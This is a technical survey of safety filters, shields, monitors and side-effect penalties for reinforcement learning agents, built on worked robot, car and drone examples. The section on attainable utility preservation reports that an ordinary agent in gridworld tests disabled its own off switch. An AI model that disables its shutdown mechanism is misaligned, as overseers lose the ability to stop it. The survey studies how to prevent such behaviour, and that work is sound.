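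In the second demonstration, the drone flies between buildings in wind that has a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. The researchers compared no shield with shields that allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The agents with limits of 3% and 5% still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, and they learned fastest and earned the most reward. With a limit of 0%, the drone flew around the buildings and earned less reward. Lower limits led to fewer crashes.

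In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report similar results for a robot crossing slippery tiles beside lava. The robot had a 10% chance of slipping, and shields with limits of 1% and 0.1% kept accidents rare. The agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training, so its reward was a poor measure of its safety.

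These experiments show that shields work when their assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about unforeseen hazards, because nobody added a new danger or changed the wind after computing the shield. In Pranger and Könighofer's study, the software generates the shield's model directly from the simulation, so the two always match. This is convenient for learning to use shields, but it rules out the mismatches that make real environments difficult.

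### Missing rules and missing features

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and barred it from surfacing early without having picked up a diver. The shielded agent never broke either rule. But the submarine also has to avoid or destroy other objects, and neither rule covers them, so the shield would not stop it from steering into one.

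The same happens with the person asleep on the floor if the specification covers only the stairs. Neither a more accurate model nor a tighter risk limit helps, because the shield computes a risk of zero.

A shield also does not generalize from the hazards in its specification to similar ones. Learned avoidance might carry over from a staircase to an open trapdoor, but a shield with the rule "never enter a stair tile" will always allow the trapdoor. A shield that was cautious near trapdoors would violate the guarantee of minimal interference, because it would block an action that the specification permits. The designers can write a broader rule, such as "never drop more than five centimetres", but the shield can apply it to the trapdoor only if its model includes the trapdoor.

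Designers can also leave out a hazard when they simplify the model. Each extra feature multiplies the number of states, so adding ten levels of temperature makes the model ten times as large. Designers therefore drop features that seem irrelevant to safety, and Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature as one that a drone's shield could ignore. But in freezing weather, ice on the rotors might make the drone slower to turn. This is a model gap, because the collision is still on the list.

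Before each check, a translation function converts the agent's observations into a state of the simplified model and discards everything else. Adding a thermometer to the drone would not help, because a warm drone and an icy one in the same cell would still become the same state, and the shield would permit the same actions for both. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a key limitation of existing shields, which treat the simplified model as fixed and correct, and proposes repairing the specification when its assumptions fail.

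### Objects the camera gets wrong

The translation from sensor data to the model's state can fail even if the model has all the right features. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the vision system misclassifies a staircase as floor, the shield checks the robot's action against the wrong state and may allow it.

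Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this by including the camera's errors in the model. Their worked example translates easily to the robot vacuum. Suppose the robot puts the probability that the next tile is floor somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and its camera then reports "floor". In tests, the camera gave this report for 70% to 90% of floor tiles, but also for 20% to 40% of stair tiles. The lowest probability of floor that fits these figures is

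(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. If the designers require a probability of at least 0.6 that driving forward is safe, the shield blocks it, because the lowest value is what counts.

The guarantee holds only if the camera's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges. In a darker flat, the camera might mistake more than 40% of stair tiles for floor, and the real probability could be lower than the shield's minimum. Scarbro and Mangal call this deployment shift and aim to guard against it only as far as feasible. The version of their method with a proof was also too slow for their largest test problems.

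*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead uses a vision system that returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal object that this probability can be wrong if the agent visits different states from those in the calibration data. Neither method helps with an object for which the model has no category. If the only categories are floor and stairs, for example, the model has to classify a sleeping person as one or the other.

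### When no safe action remains

An agent can end up outside the safe set because it started there, because the model was wrong or, with a probabilistic shield, by chance. Könighofer and colleagues explain that it is formally impossible to compute a shield if no action is safe. The designers can relax the safety requirement or choose a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the action with the lowest modeled risk. Pranger and Könighofer's software permits the actions with the lowest risk. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also permits actions whose risk is only slightly higher.

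The original safety limit no longer holds at this point, and the shield ranks actions using a model that may have just proved wrong. For example, when the robot on the waxed floor is moving at speed 2 and is two tiles from the stairs, the opponent in the worst-case game can force a fall whether the robot brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. All three actions therefore have a risk of 1, and a shield that permits the lowest-risk actions permits all of them. In a model with probabilities, braking would have the lowest risk, because the robot might not slide. Designers who use a worst-case model need to specify a preference for braking themselves.

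A fixed fallback can also cause harm, because its designer chooses it with certain emergencies in mind, but it takes effect in whatever situation the agent is in. For example, landing is sensible for a drone over a field, but not over a busy motorway. The fixed rules in the diabetes study caused harm in a similar way.

Even an ordinary replacement action can steer the agent into an unlisted hazard while the agent is still in the safe set, because "safe" here means only that the action avoids the listed hazards. Suppose the robot proposes to drive towards the stairs, and the shield replaces this with a left turn that drives it into someone who is asleep. A shield that instead offered a list of allowed actions would have let the robot turn right if that earned more reward.

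### What shields do better

Shields have a clear advantage with hazards that the designers listed and modeled correctly. Unlike avoidance learned from penalties, a shield's protection starts at the first step and doesn't fade, and no reward, however large, can override it. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests shields that learn their model, agents without a shield were generally less safe despite a strong penalty, because frequent rewards outweighed it.

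People can also inspect a specification before anything goes wrong. The water tank's rules take up three lines, and a reviewer who reads them can ask why they don't mention the water's temperature. Such an omission is much harder to spot in a neural network's learned caution. The model of the environment takes more effort to check than the rules. Pranger and Könighofer's software writes this model in a readable form, with names for regions and movement rules, but only for its own grid worlds. Elsewhere someone has to build the model by hand, which they call a formidable challenge. Their software can also handle only small state spaces. A review helps only if the reviewer thinks of the missing hazard.

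A worst-case model can protect against some events that nobody predicted. The shield in the first drone demonstration worked without a forecast of the other drone's route because it covered every route the model allowed. Similarly, the designers of the robot vacuum had a loose rug in mind when they allowed for a one-tile slide, but the same shield covers a wet patch or a nudge from the dog, as long as the robot moves no more than one extra tile. Neither shield would cover events outside its model, such as a third drone or a two-tile slide. Allowing for two-tile slides would have covered the waxed floor too, but at top speed the robot would then have to start braking eight tiles from the stairs instead of six, even on a dry floor.

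## Action filters that test and update their model

A filter could measure how far the robot vacuum actually slides, rather than always allowing for two-tile slides, and loosen its restrictions once the floor turned out to be dry. Much of the research on such filters concerns cars, trains and drones. Their speed and position vary continuously, so a filter can't store a safety result for every state, as the shield for the hall did, and uses a formula instead.

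### A braking car

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry. Its speed is v, the gap is d, and its brakes can slow it by at most B metres per second every second (m/s²). It needs v²/2B metres to stop, so its spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2B)

The safe set contains the states in which h is zero or more. A barrier condition limits how fast the car may use up its spare distance:

dh/dt ≥ −k h

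Here k is a positive number that the designer chooses. The spare distance may shrink quickly while there is plenty of it, but it has to stop shrinking as it approaches zero. Since the gap closes at speed v and the speed changes at the rate a, the left side equals −v(1 + a/B), and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ B (k h / v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, with B = 5 and k = 0.5, the car needs 40 metres to stop. When it is 100 metres from the lorry, it may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake at full force.

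This condition assumes that the filter acts continuously, but real controllers make decisions at intervals. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a rule for a train that takes this into account. If the train makes a decision at least every T seconds and its engine can accelerate it by A, it may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d

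The first two terms are the distance it may cover before the next decision, and the third is the distance it then needs to stop. With T = 1 and A = 2, our car would need a gap of 69.4 metres. When the inequality fails, the filter overrides the agent and brakes. Engineers can use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that this rule always stops the train in time.

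Both rules depend on the value of B. If the road is icy and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop, but the barrier condition still let it accelerate at that distance. The collision is on the list of hazards, so this is a model gap.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters by what they do with a forbidden action. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the lorry and must brake at between 2.5 and 5 m/s², but the agent would otherwise keep its speed. Action masking and action replacement correspond to the two kinds of shield. Masking lets the agent choose only from the permitted range, while replacement swaps a forbidden action for a safe one, such as full braking or a random pick from the range. Action projection substitutes the nearest permitted action, which here is braking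 at 2.5 m/s².

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Agents with a filter never broke the safety limits during training, while agents without one did so even after their performance had levelled off. On the drone task, replacement with random safe actions earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Projection leaves the agent at the edge of what is safe, with few permitted actions at the next step, so small numerical errors can leave the filter with no solution.

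Subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervened raised the reward further, above the average for agents without a filter. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, however, the best agent received no punishment, so whether a penalty helps probably depends on the task.

The benchmark confirms the proofs but doesn't test them against a model gap, because the filters' model allowed for every disturbance in the simulation.

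### Two monitors

A filter can detect some model gaps by comparing what happens with what the model predicts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) derive two tests from a formally verified model. The controller monitor checks whether the verified rule allows the proposed action in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the latest change is possible under the model. For example, suppose the model predicts that a car braking with full force for one second will slow from 20 to 15 metres per second. If the car slows only to 18, the change fails the model monitor's check.

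At each step, the filter applies the model monitor first. If the latest change fits the model, the agent must choose an action that passes the controller monitor; otherwise, it may choose any action. The filter therefore stops blocking actions just when the car hits the ice, and the agent could even accelerate towards the lorry. Fulton and Platzer call this "justified speculative control", reasoning that the proof no longer applies, so the agent is justified in trying actions that the faulty model forbids. The restrictions return as soon as a change fits the model again.

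The model monitor can test the model only against what happens. A car that coasts over ice moves as the model predicts, so the monitor won't detect a mismatch until the car brakes, and by then the car may be too close to an obstacle to stop.

Fulton and Platzer tested the filter on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each agent's learned policy from about 12,800 starting positions. An ordinary Q-learning agent crashed from 82% of them, while the agent with the filter never crashed. It avoided crashes largely by staying well behind the car in front, and from 96% of the positions it braked so much that it lost that car.

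They then added a disturbance that the model didn't allow for, a 5% chance that the cars would suddenly be two units closer together. The agent with the filter now crashed from 5 positions, compared with more than 10,500 for the ordinary agent. In another variant, the agent earned reward for returning to states that the model describes. This made little difference when disturbances were rare, but when their chance was 50%, it reduced the number of crash positions from 41 to 34. These disturbances were brief shifts in position, which are easier to recover from than a road that stays icy, where the brakes behave differently from the model wherever the car goes.

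### Several models at once

In a later method, Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own proof and its own pair of monitors. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It discards every model that the latest change contradicts.
2. It lets the agent choose among the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
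3. It carries out the chosen action and records what happens.

For the car, the candidates might be three road surfaces:

| Model | Full braking | Distance to stop from 20 m/s | Speed after one second of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 12 m/s |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 15 m/s |
| Icy | 2 m/s² | 100 m | 18 m/s |

At first the car has to keep 100 metres away, because the road might be icy. If it then brakes for a second and slows to 15 metres per second, only the wet model fits. The algorithm discards the other two, and from then on the car has to allow only 40 metres to stop from its original speed.

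Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if the true model is among the candidates. Observations never contradict the true model, so the algorithm never discards it, and every action the agent takes is safe under it. The proof also requires that some action is always safe under all the remaining models. Adding candidates makes this requirement harder to satisfy and makes the agent more cautious until it rules some out.

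A second version of the algorithm favours actions that distinguish between the models. For example, the car could check for ice by tapping its brakes while the lorry is still far away. If every wrong model can be refuted by some safe action in every state, the algorithm almost surely ends up with only the true one.

In a test with simulated cars, an unknown factor changed the effect of accelerating and braking from one run to the next. Over 1,000 training runs, the new method caused no crashes, while the 2018 method caused 204. The new method also earned more reward. The candidate models included the true one, as the proof requires.

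### When every candidate is wrong

Suppose the road is covered in black ice, on which full braking slows the car by only 1 m/s². From 20 m/s the car needs 200 metres to stop, but even under the icy model it is allowed to come within 100 metres before it brakes. After a second of braking its speed is 19 m/s, which contradicts all three models, so the algorithm discards them. Fulton and Platzer's code allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so with no models left it allows every action, including full acceleration.

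The car was too close before it had any evidence, and then the filter removed its restrictions. Designers can fix the second problem with an extra rule, such as braking whenever no model remains, but the proof doesn't cover that rule. The first problem is harder to fix, because a filter can't allow for ice that is worse than in any of its models.

Discarding models also causes problems if the world changes. Suppose the car brakes on a dry stretch, discards the icy model and then reaches a frozen bridge. It no longer has the correct model. Krasowski and colleagues point out that one of the candidates has to be correct at all times. Fulton and Platzer partly address this by restoring the full set whenever the agent starts a new subtask, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing after an intersection. This helps only if the change coincides with a new subtask.

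Fulton and Platzer's software can generate candidate models, so engineers don't have to write every one by hand. It changes a model and its proof together, for example by adding noise to the brakes or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. But it can add only the kinds of error that designers thought to include, unless it learns a model from earlier data.

### One proof for a range of values

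A list of models covers only the values on the list. Feng and colleagues instead prove a rule for a whole range of values and narrow the range while the agent is running. In one example, a train's real acceleration differs from the commanded acceleration, u:

a = θu + φ

The train's designers don't know θ or φ, but they have a lower bound for θ and an upper bound for φ. With a maximum braking command of B, the train can count on slowing by at least

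θ_low · B − φ_high

Suppose B is 5, θ is at least 0.4, and φ is at most 0.5. The guaranteed braking is then 1.5 m/s², so a train travelling at 20 m/s needs 133 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s², and the train needs about 45 metres. The engineers complete the proof once, before the train runs, so the filter only has to put new numbers into the formula.

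The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designers set a limit on the total risk, such as one in ten million per run, and each statistical update uses up part of it. Averaging many measurements gives a tighter bound for the same risk. To prevent cherry-picking, the program that decides which measurements to combine has no access to their values, and the filter never reuses a measurement in a later update. Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is no more than the limit, provided the real world fits the equations.

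They tested the method on simulated trains, a robot that has to find a bridge over a river in the dark, and an aircraft that has to avoid another. The table compares average returns after training:

| Task | No filter | Filter with fixed bounds | Filter with learned bounds | Crashes in training without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
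| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot and river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Two aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Agents with either filter never crashed during or after training. The filter with fixed bounds greatly reduced their return, and with it the robot never learned to cross the river. Learning the bounds recovered more than half of the lost return in every task, and nearly all of it for the aircraft.

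In the aircraft example, the second aircraft may or may not follow the standard rules for avoiding collisions. The filter treats it as an adversary until there is enough evidence that it follows them, and only then permits a gentler manoeuvre.

### Hidden changes in friction, mass and gravity

Feng and colleagues' method requires equations in which only certain quantities are unknown. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, learn the dynamics from data instead. Their filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

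predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₙgₙ(s, a)

The functions g₁ to gₙ are neural networks that the researchers train in advance and then freeze. The weights b₁ to bₙ are numbers that the filter recalculates from recent movements. If the floor becomes slippery, updating these weights may be enough to describe the change without retraining the networks. The policy also receives the weights, so it can adapt its behaviour. The shield in the diabetes study likewise adjusted to each patient without retraining.

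When the robot is far from any hazard, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it draws several actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads and subtracts a safety margin. The margin grows when recent predictions have been inaccurate. The filter then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that are still safe. If none is safe, it takes the highest-scoring one.

The paper proves a bound on the proportion of steps that cause harm in the long run:

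δ + ε(1 − δ)

δ is the chance that a prediction is off by more than the margin, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 if a safe action is always available. The researchers set δ to 2%, which would still permit 20 harmful steps in 1,000. If ε were 0.1, the bound would rise to about 12%. This guarantee is much weaker than the proofs for the train, and it assumes that the margins stay accurate when conditions change.

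Kwon and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated robots that had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. During training, they set gravity, friction, mass and two other properties to values between 0.3 and 1.7. For the tests, they used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Their full method combines the filter with an extra safety term in training, and they compared it with six other algorithms.

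The combined method had one of the best balances between return and safety on every task, even though only the other algorithms received the true values of the hidden properties. It reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The filter had to check actions on 7% to 29% of steps, and the method increased running time by 5% to 45%.

These results are good evidence that a filter can cope with changed dynamics somewhat beyond its training range, but they don't show how far beyond. The researchers warn of false confidence if the training data poorly cover extreme conditions, and they recommend using the filter as one layer of protection among several.

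### Learning probabilities from experience

Two papers from 2026 return to finite models like the robot's hall and learn the probabilities in them. Suppose the robot has braked N times on a rug and slid in a proportion p of them. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a range that contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − δ:

p ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

If δ = 0.01 and the robot slides in 20% of cases, the range for the probability of a slide is about 4% to 36% after 100 observations, and 18% to 22% after 10,000. Rare accidents are a problem for this method because, even if the robot never slides, it takes about 2.6 million observations to show that the probability is below one in a thousand.

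*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates such ranges during training and periodically recomputes the shield. Suppose an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to harm, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield is safer at first, but the agent gathers no more data about a blocked action, so the range may never narrow. The optimistic shield lets the agent keep gathering data, but the action's risk may turn out to be above the limit.

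The method also requires a complete list of the states each action can lead to. If the list for braking includes a one-tile slide but not a two-tile slide, the learned model gives the two-tile slide zero probability, however much data the robot collects. The robot could therefore learn that slides have become more frequent, but not that the waxed floor has made them longer.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, engineers collect data beforehand, from earlier runs or a simulator, and compute a shield for the worst probabilities within the ranges learned from it. With high confidence, this shield keeps the total risk within the limit from the start of training. In the experiments, the agent's return improved with more samples, because the ranges narrowed and ruled out fewer policies.

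This shield also avoids the problem in Heck and colleagues' example of the coin toss, the two rooms and the 50% limit, because the agent must divide its risk budget between the rooms before the toss. The agent can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which lets it take the bad action only in the left room.

Now suppose the data show only that the coin sends the robot left with a probability between 40% and 60%. The same division could make the total risk 60%, so the shield rejects it. The shield would accept a budget of 83% for the left room, because 0.6 × 0.83 is just under 0.5. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, such a shield permits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case.

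If someone waxes the floor after the engineers have collected the data, the true probability of a slide may lie outside the learned range. More data from the old floor would make this more likely by narrowing the range.

### Better models with the same list of harms

All these methods learn how the world behaves, but people still decide what counts as harm. The adaptive shield starts with a set of safe states, and the robust shield starts with a logical formula. Kwon and colleagues' filter uses a cost function, and the train has a point it must not pass. Feng and colleagues do not allow the safety condition to change as the agent learns. These filters can therefore narrow a model gap but not a specification gap.

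The robot at the river comes closest to an exception, because its safety condition includes an unknown, the position of the bridge. But its designers had already listed falling into the river as a harm. The robot learns where it can cross, but it couldn't learn in this way to avoid people fishing on the bank as well.

The lists of safety requirements in this research are also short. Krasowski and colleagues found that recent studies mostly require a system to stay stable, or to reach a goal without entering forbidden areas. They note that real safety rules, such as traffic rules, are more complicated.

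A better model can increase exposure to an unlisted hazard. While the robot vacuum's model is uncertain about how slippery the floor is, the filter keeps the robot slow near the stairs, which also protects anyone asleep there. Once the model has learned that the floor is dry, the filter lets the robot go faster. The robot's risk of falling stays within the limit, but a person asleep near the stairs is less protected than before.

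If the robot passes the sleeper without touching them, its movements fit the model and the model monitor detects nothing. If it sucks in the sleeper's hair and jams, its wheels no longer turn as the model predicts, and the monitor detects the mismatch. This warning is useful, although it comes after the harm has begun. But Fulton and Platzer's 2018 algorithm responds to a mismatch by lifting the restrictions on the agent, whereas a filter that treated unfamiliar situations as dangerous could switch off the motor.

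## Safeguards that need no list of hazards

A filter that switches off the motor in unfamiliar situations doesn't need a rule about hair, because it uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for danger. Other methods use lasting change, doubt about the reward, or the lack of a human precedent. None of these is the same as harm, so each is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with harm.

### Unfamiliarity

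Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter for robots that work from camera images. It uses a learned world model, which compresses each image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how an action will change them. Labels on the training recordings mark visible failures, and from these a classifier learns a margin, ℓ(z), which is negative in a failure. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter then computes the worst margin the robot will meet even if it does its best to stay safe:

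V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

The maximum is over the robot's actions, and z′ is the predicted next state. The states where V is zero or more form a learned version of the safe set. If a proposed action would bring V too close to zero, the filter substitutes a fallback action that keeps V as high as possible.

All this relies on the world model's predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated car has to stay out of two areas, but no recording shows a car inside the second. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into that area, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place, so a filter that uses this prediction lets the car drive in.

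Seo and colleagues therefore train several extra networks to predict the next z, ten for the car and five for a robot arm. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data, while elsewhere nothing makes them agree. Each network predicts a probability distribution, and the disagreement between them is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

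where H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose every network gives a robot vacuum a 10% chance of sliding on a rug. The average prediction is then identical to each separate one, so u is zero even though the robot may or may not slide. If half the networks are sure it will slide and half are sure it won't, each prediction is narrow but their average is spread out, so u is large. The formula thus picks out ignorance and leaves out known chance.

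The filter counts ignorance as a kind of failure:

failure set = known failures ∪ { predictions with u > ε }

The filter computes V from this larger set, so the robot also avoids states that would force it into something the model can't predict.

### How to set the threshold

The threshold, ε, comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to find a limit that new cases of the same kind will rarely exceed. For a task with stacked blocks, the researchers held back 100 recordings from training. They scored each recording by the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stay below, and set ε to the 96th smallest score. When a new recording from the same source is ranked with these 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places, so the probability that its score is no higher than ε is at least 96/101, or about 95%.

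This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones, because the calculation uses no examples of them. A filter with an infinitely high threshold would also satisfy the false-alarm guarantee, but it would never detect anything. Detection depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong, and networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake.

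### A car, a stack of blocks and a Jenga tower

The test closest to a specification gap used 1,000 recordings of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region, so the filter had no examples of failure. It still correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the filter's threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

In a second test, the car had to avoid an obstacle that appeared in only a few recordings. A filter that used only known failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for a filter that also used disagreement. From 181 difficult starting positions, the first filter kept the car safe 63% of the time and the second 82%, but across all starting positions the two did about equally well. With 500 added random recordings instead of 50, the filters were also equally accurate at telling safe states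 from unsafe ones, so disagreement helps mainly where data is scarce.

The task with stacked blocks was harder. A simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. In the varied version, the blocks differed in size, weight and friction.

| Blocks | Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
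| Standard | Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Standard | Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Varied | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
| Varied | Known failures | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| Varied | Known failures and disagreement | 64% | 22% | 14% |

The filter with disagreement was safer but intervened much more often. On standard blocks, it overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the other filter. A version that didn't separate ignorance from chance had a slightly lower failure rate, at 18%, but ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

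Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 8% of the replays with the new filter and in 82% with the filter that used only known failures. The training data lacked most of the ways the tower could fall, but the list of failures already included a falling tower and a falling block. The tests are therefore good evidence about model gaps but weaker evidence about harms that nobody listed.

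When even the fallback action leads to high disagreement, the robot stops and a person has to take over. Changing the colour of the target block didn't trigger this, but larger changes to the scene did. The paper offers no guarantee for the system as a whole, and it assumes that the robot starts in familiar conditions and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

### Lasting change

A robot vacuum can predict perfectly well what happens when it knocks over a vase, so disagreement won't protect the vase. But the robot can't put the pieces back together. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built a penalty on this. They define R(x; s) as a number between 0 and 1 that shows how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

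d = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

Here sₜ is the current state, s′ is a baseline state and |S| is the number of states. The agent's reward becomes r − βd, where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot's model has 25 positions, a vase that is whole or broken, and a person who is unhurt or permanently injured. That makes 100 states. If travel time doesn't count, breaking the vase makes the 50 states with a whole vase unreachable, so d is 0.5. Permanently injuring the person also gives 0.5, because the formula counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but someone then has to decide which ones matter, which is part of the problem the penalty was meant to avoid.

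The baseline for measuring an agent's side effects is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it was rewarded for. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have without the agent.

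Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then following both cases forward to catch delayed effects. This removed both problems in their tests. The method still needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes, so it would receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it too.

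With relative reachability, the agent also avoided pushing a box into a corner, one of the hidden hazards in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. It took a slightly longer route that kept the box movable. But the researchers chose the penalty weight β separately for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. Designers who don't know about a hazard have no such score. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

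### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by its effect on other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and estimates how well it could do on each. Qᵢ(s, a) is the estimate for the i-th function after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The new reward is

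r(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, worth 4, 5 and 6 points if it does nothing, and 4, 3 and 5 if it breaks a vase. The total change is 3 out of 15, or 0.2. With the paper's standard weight, λ = 0.67, the robot loses about 0.13 points.

The auxiliary functions can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that broken equipment or spilt paint gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers failed to write down. In the gridworld with the box, five random functions were enough. In five small tests, an ordinary agent pushed the box into the corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch, but avoided the other two side effects. An agent that planned ahead with the new reward avoided all five.

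The formula penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue those goals better than one that is shut down, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage disabling the switch. However, the formula also penalises useful improvements.

If λ is too high, the agent stops completing its task. In these tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The fraction in the formula was then 1, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

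Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live, die and spread. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. Disturbing fragile green patterns counted as a side effect but did not change its reward. A single auxiliary function was enough, and it came from a network that had learned during 100,000 random steps to compress the agent's view of the game into one number.

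| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are useful, given that the penalty contained no information about green cells, but a good deal of damage remains, and the researchers note that the agent can still make harmful mistakes while it learns. With a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent protected the green cells better in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty mostly wandered without scoring.

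### A list of permitted changes

A constraint can also turn the usual list round and name the changes an agent may make. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, give the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. It has to know which of these it may move, open or get dirty. In Zhang and colleagues' view, a trustworthy agent should change only the features that its user has explicitly allowed it to change:

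a feature may change only if it is on the permitted list

As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the method, the agent first looks for a plan that leaves every uncertain feature alone. If there isn't one, it asks the user about a few features and plans again. It picks the questions by minimax regret, which means that it minimises how much worse it could do than with the best choice of questions, across all possible answers. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh aim to minimise the number of questions the agent asks before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops.

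Forgetting an item is dangerous with a list of forbidden changes but only inconvenient here, because the robot leaves the carpet alone until someone gives permission. However, this protects only features that the robot's model includes. If the model doesn't represent whether someone is asleep, the robot can't lock that feature or ask about it. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the change penalties also depend on the agent's description of the world, and that methods in this field generally target side effects that are significant but not critical to safety.

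### Doubt about the reward

An agent can instead treat its reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers choose a reward because it works well in the environments they had in mind, so the reward gives little evidence of what they would want in other environments.

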